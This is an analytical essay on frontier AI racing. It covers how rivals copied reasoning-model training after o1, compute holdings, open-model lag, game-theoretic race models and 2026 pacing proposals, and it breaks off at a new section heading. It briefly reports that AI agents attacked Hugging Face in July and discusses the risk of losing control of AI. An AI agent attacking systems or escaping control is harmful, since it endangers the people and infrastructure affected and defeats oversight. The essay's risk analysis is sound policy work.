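OpenAI disclosed very little about o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Scores rose with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each problem. The announcement doesn't give the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage.

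The table lists developer-reported scores on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores are percentages for a single attempt unless otherwise noted.

| Model | First shown | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6 | 73.3 | Unknown |
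| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5 | 58.5 | Unknown |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0 | 65.2 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3 (January version) | 74.2 (January version) | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 | 93.3 on the 2025 exam, majority of 64 attempts | 84.6, majority of 64 attempts | Over 10²⁶ |
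| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The first two Chinese models matched o1-preview in mathematics but were well behind it in science. By January, R1 had caught up with the full version of o1 on AIME, where o1 scored 74.4, and was a few points behind o1's score of 77.3 on GPQA Diamond.

DeepSeek is the only one of these developers to have described its method in detail. It started from V3-Base, an ordinary pretrained model. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether the final result was right and in the required format. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

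$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. This comparison saves memory and computation because the usual alternative needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this procedure alone raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected good answers.

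DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used much less compute than pretraining. On 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, it took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1, a total of about 142,000 chip-hours. Training V3, the base model, had taken 2.79 million. A lab that already had such a base model could have repeated both final runs on 512 chips in under 12 days, though DeepSeek had also run earlier experiments on a smaller model.

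The other developers also added reasoning to models they had already pretrained. Alibaba used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The figure in the table covers only that model's pretraining on 18 trillion tokens and assumes about six operations per parameter per token. Google used Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of its smaller models. xAI applied reinforcement learning to its very large Grok 3. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer either immediately or after extended reasoning.

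### What the o1 case shows about followers

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, although its o1 figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is speculative. A run of R1's size needs about 1,300 H100s for 90 days. R1 is therefore good evidence that a skilled team can follow a frontier lab without having as many chips.

Chips were much less useful without the right team. Meta's lab used about 250,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, nearly 200 times what a run of R1's size needs. But it seems not to have released a frontier-size reasoning model until Muse Spark in April 2026, 19 months after o1-preview.

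Gaps between release dates also overstate how long other firms took to work out the method. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days between the announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet building a product around the method.

But this case favoured followers, because the basic recipe was simple and a computer could mark the answers. Rivals also had plenty of hints. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that OpenAI had published relevant research and hired a specialist in the field, and that every major lab was publishing on related ideas by mid-2024. In July 2024, Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry. A method that nobody outside one lab had thought about could stay exclusive for much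 longer.

DeepSeek may have had some indirect help from OpenAI's models. Its pretraining data included web pages containing a significant number of answers those models had generated, although Guo and colleagues say DeepSeek didn't add them deliberately. But the models' hidden chains of thought would have been difficult to copy.

R1's publication then made the method easier for others to adopt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1's pipeline as the de facto reference for training reasoning models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that many Chinese companies took only six months to get roughly level with the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some had started building their own base models only after DeepSeek's success.

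### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Reasoning training produced large gains on models small enough to pretrain on thousands of chips. Followers would get much less from a method that helped only in far larger runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), from Henry Josephson's group at the University of Chicago, examines which kind of improvement has mattered most.

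They measured compute-equivalent gain, the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

A gain of 2 means the new method does the same job with half the compute. Some gains were estimated from published results. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, matched one of the best earlier translation systems with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20.

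They also trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They then counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final error. If it never reached that error, they compared the two at a higher one.

| Improvement | Gain from published results | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
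|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the model processes each token) | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier tokens) | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory during inference) | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
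| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a stable range) | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of a chip's memory) | About 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three combined | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first four as compute-dependent, meaning their main benefits appear at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain.

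The experiments support this only weakly. They left out the two largest improvements, and neither of the two attention methods they tested ever beat the unmodified model. The increase from 0.52 to 0.96 may continue to 5 or level off at 1, and testing two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two isn't enough to tell which. Multi-query attention mainly speeds up inference, which the tests didn't measure. The three improvements that supposedly help at every scale also lost much of their combined benefit in the larger model.

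A reply to Josephson's forum version of the article raised the more basic objection that an improvement can work best in huge models and still be discoverable in tiny ones. It said researchers had first demonstrated the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take one H100 about seven hours. Sanderson and colleagues similarly distinguish the scale at which researchers discover an improvement from the scale at which they see its full benefit.

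There is better evidence that gains can grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued, the gain would exceed 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP, but that is many orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable.

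If a new method followed the same pattern, smaller followers would fall further behind even after they learned it. At the slope in those measurements, a follower with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would get about a quarter of the leader's gain from the method. Measured in old-method compute, the gap between them would grow from 30-fold to over 120-fold.

Validating a new method is a separate problem. Epoch AI recounts that Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. But OpenAI accurately forecast some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute.

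Followers can skip most of this testing once a rival's model has worked, so Josephson's finding bears more on who can discover a method than on who can copy it. Copying still takes compute, however. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though both can learn from other labs.

### How far behind open models are

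The most capable open-weight models of early 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index, according to an estimate Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published in May (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The gap was about 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, but the difference is too small to show that open models were falling further behind.

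Other measures of how far open models trail closed ones vary. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, but that the best closed model was well ahead of both.

Cloutier and colleagues ran many of the relevant benchmarks themselves. On their combined score, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. DeepSeek took ten weeks to beat o1-preview on AIME alone. They date the next generation from Claude Opus 4.5 and its success at long coding jobs, and open models caught up in that generation in five to six months.

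In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed little, if anything, to K3.

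These lags are measured from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a leading lab keeps a finished model private. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If a follower started only when it saw the product, the discoverer's lead would be this private period plus the public lag. With GPT-4's delay and a four-month lag, the lead would be about 11 months, or more than two 20-week sprints.

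Labs have become more secretive in some respects. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta first offered Muse Spark only through its own services. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral have released open models, though none as good as the top Chinese ones, according to Understanding AI.

Other firms have become more open. Epoch AI notes that Baidu abandoned its closed approach for ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's influence. But a lab can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model, and nobody outside the labs can measure what they leave out. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the newest American methods are less likely to become public than DeepSeek's were.

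### Who passes every filter

The table applies five conditions in turn to runs of four sizes, using the figures from earlier sections. For 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, it uses the latest known holdings, mostly from the end of 2025. For 10²⁸ it uses projections for the end of 2026, because almost nobody had enough chips before then. The last column assumes a case like o1, where rivals can see the result but the discoverer hasn't explained it. A dagger (†) marks a judgement.

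| Run, and H100e needed for 90 days | Enough chips | Control within 90 days | Legal freedom | Capable team | Likely access to the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP: 3.2 million | Google†, Microsoft†, Amazon†, Meta†, OpenAI†, Anthropic† (6) | Google†, OpenAI† (2) | The same 2† | The same 2 | The same 2† |
| 10²⁷ FLOP: 320,000 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, CoreWeave† (9) | Google, Microsoft†, Amazon†, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX† (7) | The same 7† | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta†, SpaceX† (5) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic† (3) |
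| 10²⁶ FLOP: 32,000 | Those 9, plus ByteDance, Alibaba†, Tencent†, Baidu†, Huawei†, Mistral†, Nebius†, G42†, Humain† and the US Energy Department (19) | All except Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius† (16) | The same 16† | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft†, Amazon†, ByteDance†, Alibaba†, Mistral† (10) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic†, Alibaba† (4) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP: 3,200 | Those 19, plus DeepSeek†, Moonshot†, Zhipu†, MiniMax†, SoftBank†, Sarvam AI and public machines in Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea (29) | All except Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius† (26) | The same 26† | The 10 firms above, plus Tencent†, Baidu†, Huawei†, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax†, G42† (18) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic†, DeepSeek†, Alibaba† (5) |

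The 10²⁸ row is the least certain. OpenAI would have to divert about a quarter of the chips that serve its users. Google would qualify only if its fleet grew about as fast as the world's in 2026 and it took chips from advertising. Anthropic may have enough chips in total, but in several incompatible designs. Nobody has publicly shown they can train one model on 3.2 million H100e, more than twice what Colossus 2 holds, so the true number could easily be zero.

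The count of holders at 10²⁷ FLOP assigns Oracle's and CoreWeave's chips to their tenants. SpaceX qualifies because it has roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents that it hasn't rented out. ByteDance narrowly misses the 90-day limit, but chips from the Hong Kong stockpile would bring it within the limit and make it the tenth holder.

The Chinese entries at 10²⁶ assume that each company's share of China's chips matches its share of data-centre capacity. On that basis, Baidu and Huawei would each have roughly 40,000 to 60,000 H100e. The entries for Mistral, G42 and Humain depend on chips the companies have announced or have approval to buy but may not have installed. At 10²⁵, the named holders are only a fraction of the total, because many ordinary cloud customers could rent 3,200 H100s.

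Legal restrictions don't rule out any holder, because no government is known to require permission before a training run, but they do reduce the compute that some holders can use. Chinese companies may lose their rented American chips after the 90-day transition, and G42's approval to receive chips expires in April 2027. Some officials in Washington also want to put Chinese model makers on trade blacklists, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Blacklisting would hurt their business abroad but wouldn't stop them from training models on chips in China.

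A team counts as capable if it has trained a model with about a tenth of the run's compute. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu easily qualify for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, since Epoch AI estimates that their models took 4 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei might qualify for a 10²⁶ FLOP run too. One of South Korea's model developers could join the 10²⁵ row if the government gave it enough chips.

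The last column depends most on judgement. It includes the firms that showed a comparable model within 100 days of o1-preview, plus Anthropic, based on hearsay. If the discoverer kept even the result secret, the column would include only the discoverer and any rival that learned of it through theft or a new recruit.

If the discoverer published the method, every capable team could use it. The number of firms able to complete a training run in 90 days would rise from five to 18 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but only from three to five at 10²⁷. Publication would matter more at the old frontier if the method made training ten times as efficient, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run could then match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training. The number of firms able to do a run of that size in 90 days would rise from four to ten.

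## Whether more sprinters make the race more dangerous

Three to five firms could probably complete a 90-day training run of GPT-6 Astra's size, and about ten could do one a tenth as large if the new method were public. The argument about dispersed compute relies on the assumption that each additional firm adds to the danger. Most support for that assumption comes from mathematical models of races in which developers can move faster by giving up safety.

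### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and a maximum $\mu$ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

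A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If $\mu$ is 10, that point will rarely change the winner. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest, careful team by dropping all precautions.

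Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s_1$, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below $s_1 - \Delta$, which is then also the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets $1 - e$ with probability $s_1$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s_1 - \Delta \le s_1(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s_1 \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

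The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is $\Delta/e$, or complete safety if $\Delta$ is larger than $e$. With $e = 1$ and a lead of $\Delta = 0.2$, its safety level is 0.2 and it causes a disaster four times out of five.

More teams make the lead smaller. On average, $n$ random points divide the range from 0 to $\mu$ into $n + 1$ equal stretches, and the gap between the top two teams is one of them. The expected lead is therefore $\mu/(n+1)$. When $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the overall probability of disaster is

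$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

| Teams | Expected lead | Disaster risk if µ = e | Disaster risk if µ = 2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | µ/3 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | µ/6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | µ/11 | 91% | 82% |

Only the ratio of $\mu$ to $e$ matters in this version, so halving the enmity moves the teams from the third column to the fourth. Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real AI developers, so the percentages aren't forecasts, and their direction is more informative. The expected lead halves when the number of teams rises from two to five, and falls by less than half when it rises from five to ten.

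Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With $\mu = e$ and two teams, the risk is then 50 per cent instead of 67. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position can only respond to the average case.

If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take large risks in this version, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At $e = 0.5$, five teams are safer than two once $\mu$ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 per cent in either case. At $\mu = 6$, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. If capabilities were public, the same increase in teams would raise the risk from 8 to 19 per cent. Extra teams therefore make the race safer only if capabilities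 are secret and winning depends much more on skill than on cutting corners.

### What a thin lead costs

The model does not include time, but its leads are easy to convert into time. If luck and skill could separate the fastest and slowest teams by up to a year, the expected lead would be four months with two teams, two months with five and 33 days with ten. A leader that spends longer than its lead on extra safety work loses first place, unless its rivals do the same work.

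The leader would need time to test a new model for dangerous abilities, find the causes of any bad behaviour and retrain it. More staff can speed up some of this, but retraining and retesting still take weeks. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would use up about 70 per cent of a two-month lead and would exceed a 33-day lead.

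Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor. In the five-team example, a lab that waited that long alone would probably lose its lead.

### Unequal holders, landlords and later finishers

When capabilities are public, only the two strongest teams affect the leader's choice. If their capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8, adding ten teams at 0.3 leaves the lead at 0.2. A holder of 30,000 chips would therefore put little pressure on a lab with 600,000, even though both might appear on a list of sprinters. A sixth lab as large as the first five would add far more pressure.

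Equal draws describe the world poorly because a few companies own most of the chips, but compute at the very top is close to even. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind at the end of 2025 was only about 9 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and the estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. With five teams and equal draws, the expected gap between the top two teams would be a fifth of the leader's expected capability.

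A discoverer's head start could matter more than chips. The number of sprinters matters most when the method leaks early. If rivals learned of it only from a finished product, the discoverer might be many months ahead, and it would hardly matter whether three firms or ten then began to copy it.

The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity and assumes that each team acts independently. Google competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic owes Google at least $111.1 billion for compute. Google therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, which should lower its enmity. SpaceX's right to take back its chips could increase the danger, because a tenant that expected to lose its cluster in 90 days would be tempted to start its final run at once and skip some of the tests.

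Extra sprinters may also look safer than they are because the model ends the race when the first AI appears. A reckless team in third place therefore does no harm in the model, but in reality it might finish its own run a month later. If every completed system had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23 per cent with five systems and 40 per cent with ten, even without any racing pressure. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could partly reduce this risk by using their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. They expect this to work less well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

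The trade-off between safety and speed is open to dispute. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says labs have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices after losing recruits to it. Both mechanisms probably make ordinary products safer, but they would help less in a sprint, because customers can't judge an unreleased model and recruitment takes longer than a training run.

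### Later models, experiments and games

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a model of states competing to use a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, information about rivals can reduce or raise the risk, because states compete less if they discover they are far apart but have reason to compete harder if they discover they are close.

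This result matters for AI because nobody knows how decisive a lead would be. If being a month ahead only meant better sales for a month, a sixth or seventh sprinter would add little danger. An extra sprinter would add much more danger if the first lab to finish could use its model to improve the next one so fast that nobody caught up.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, it may deploy even while behind. By this reasoning, a weak Gulf or European project would be less worrying than a strong Chinese one, even if each counted as one sprinter.

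Human players seem to react to their position in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The maximum private risk varied across three treatments. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. A race with more entrants has more people behind, but a laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

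Newer theory also finds that the number of firms affects the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This may be the most relevant of the models, since the installed stock of chips is also fixed during a sprint. The paper also summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that share the risk of a disaster. In their model, the firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but don't when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

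That last finding seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where ignorance is safest. But the teams in that paper's model choose once and can't make a deal, while firms that want to keep to a slower pace over time need to see whether the others are cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

The longest record of people acting out such a race comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which at least four teams represent governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the game's three lead facilitators, who had run 43 games over nearly 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

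Company teams usually emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was typically more than one winner. When a race had a clear loser, the loser often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, for instance through nationalisation or a public-private partnership, and they often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down.

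These are recollections by people who run a game about the risks of an AI race, and the game's rules encourage racing. The games can't show how likely any outcome is, but they suggest that losers may attack the winner instead of accepting defeat, a danger the simpler models leave out.

### The danger of having only one or two sprinters

This analysis doesn't cover what the winner does with its power. If a company used a perfectly reliable AI to take over a country, *Racing to the Precipice* would count that as a success. Its model includes no payoffs for people outside the race.

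With only one or two possible sprinters, the winner might have abilities in hacking, persuasion and weapons research that nobody else could match. Customers and governments would depend on it because they had no comparable supplier. Its safety claims would be hard to check, since no other lab could reproduce the system. Courts and elections might be too slow to restrain the company, or might lose their power over it if it became indispensable to the state. A second sprinter would help only if it stayed independent, and two firms can collude far more easily than ten. A temporary lead could also become permanent. Pilz and colleagues point out that early leaders can entrench themselves through network effects and economies of scale, and that in direct contests a small advantage can bring very large rewards.

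Critics of the leading labs recommend different remedies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to trusting Amodei with so much power while his company is winning the race. He also thinks a race between a few unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he is not arguing for more competitors. He stresses that regulation can change what companies find profitable. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and said their request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext for a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries that rules written for frontier labs would shut out newcomers. He also distrusts the regulator, because Amodei's plan discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

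People who prefer fewer racers reply that a small group is easier to watch. Pilz and colleagues want governments to focus on the largest compute investors, because these will probably find dangerous capabilities first. They argue that as more developers reach those capabilities, coordination gets harder and accidents and misuse become more likely. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams and agreeing on common aims, which would reduce the number of racers and their enmity. A joint project could also give several firms or governments a share in the result, though it would still concentrate enormous power in one organisation.

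We can use the race model to compare the risk of disaster with the risk that a winner whose AI works will abuse its power. Suppose that such abuse would be as bad as a disaster and, generously, that having five racers would prevent all of it. At $\mu = 2e$, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent, so five would be better only if a successful winner of the two-team race had more than a 44 per cent chance of abusing its power. If capability mattered six times as much, the threshold would be about 12 per cent. The case for more racers is therefore much stronger if AI is fairly easy to make safe.

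More sprinters can act as a check on the winner only if they finish soon after it, but a close finish leaves the winner less time for safety work. A four-month lead, for example, gives the winner four months to run tests, during which nobody can match it. Adding sprinters shortens that period. Outside inspection could weaken this trade-off by checking a leader that has no close rival, provided that the inspectors had enough access and somebody could act on what they found.

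### Agreement among five or twenty

A slowdown is easier to agree on when there are fewer racers. Five parties form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190. If each party had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that every party kept it would be 77 per cent with five parties and 36 per cent with twenty. Five parties can also station inspectors at each other's sites without much expense. The larger group would probably include firms with little to lose if the deal collapsed.

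Each lab might still prefer to keep going while the others slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs this way in July 2026, when researchers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but no lab felt able to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter published on 28 July. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

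The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately, as Fortune (2026) quotes it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. It doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The employees signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind any company.

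Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could cause catastrophic damage. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
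2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not affect a sprint, since a lab can complete one without releasing anything.

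The second step was challenged under competition law within a week, when four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down and had thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down but not to a company doing so by itself. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

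Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs would have faced less legal risk if they had presented their plan as joint work on safety protocols that would result in slower releases. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said the labs could start without an exemption.

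China is a harder problem for the third step. Amodei wants to cooperate on safety while keeping the export controls that help the United States stay ahead. In the race model, this means protecting the lead and using part of it for safety. But Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back, and China Daily called it a club that had written its rules before inviting its members, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If Beijing believes that, the plan will increase enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would also encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder. Officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

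Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer. But when being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It is unknown whether that gap would suit such a bargain, and neither government has offered one.

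### Whom the promises cover

By the end of November, the two leading independent labs had accepted evaluators and Anthropic had delayed one training run, but these steps are partial. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are admitting evaluators without the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as an experiment instead of a permanent commitment. Small-scale research continues and the company still has its chips, so it could drop the delay and start its own sprint if a rival announced a breakthrough in December.

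Google was still moving quickly. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had supported the September essay, but his support hadn't committed the company to a slower schedule.

The promises in the letter and the essays don't cover ByteDance, Alibaba or G42, or cloud providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which could rent chips to a developer that had made no promises. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and he prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to caps on compute. A firm with 32,000 H100s and a method ten times as efficient might therefore fall outside the law when it started training and reach roughly the old frontier 90 days later. The law would then apply only after someone had tested the model's capabilities.

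## What oversight bodies would see, and how soon

American law doesn't require a company to tell the federal government when it starts a large training run. The European Union has a notification rule, and California and New York have rules on risk assessments and incidents. How soon any of these authorities would learn of a rapid scale-up depends on the size of the run, the developer's revenue and whether it plans to release the model.

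### One run under the rules of December 2026

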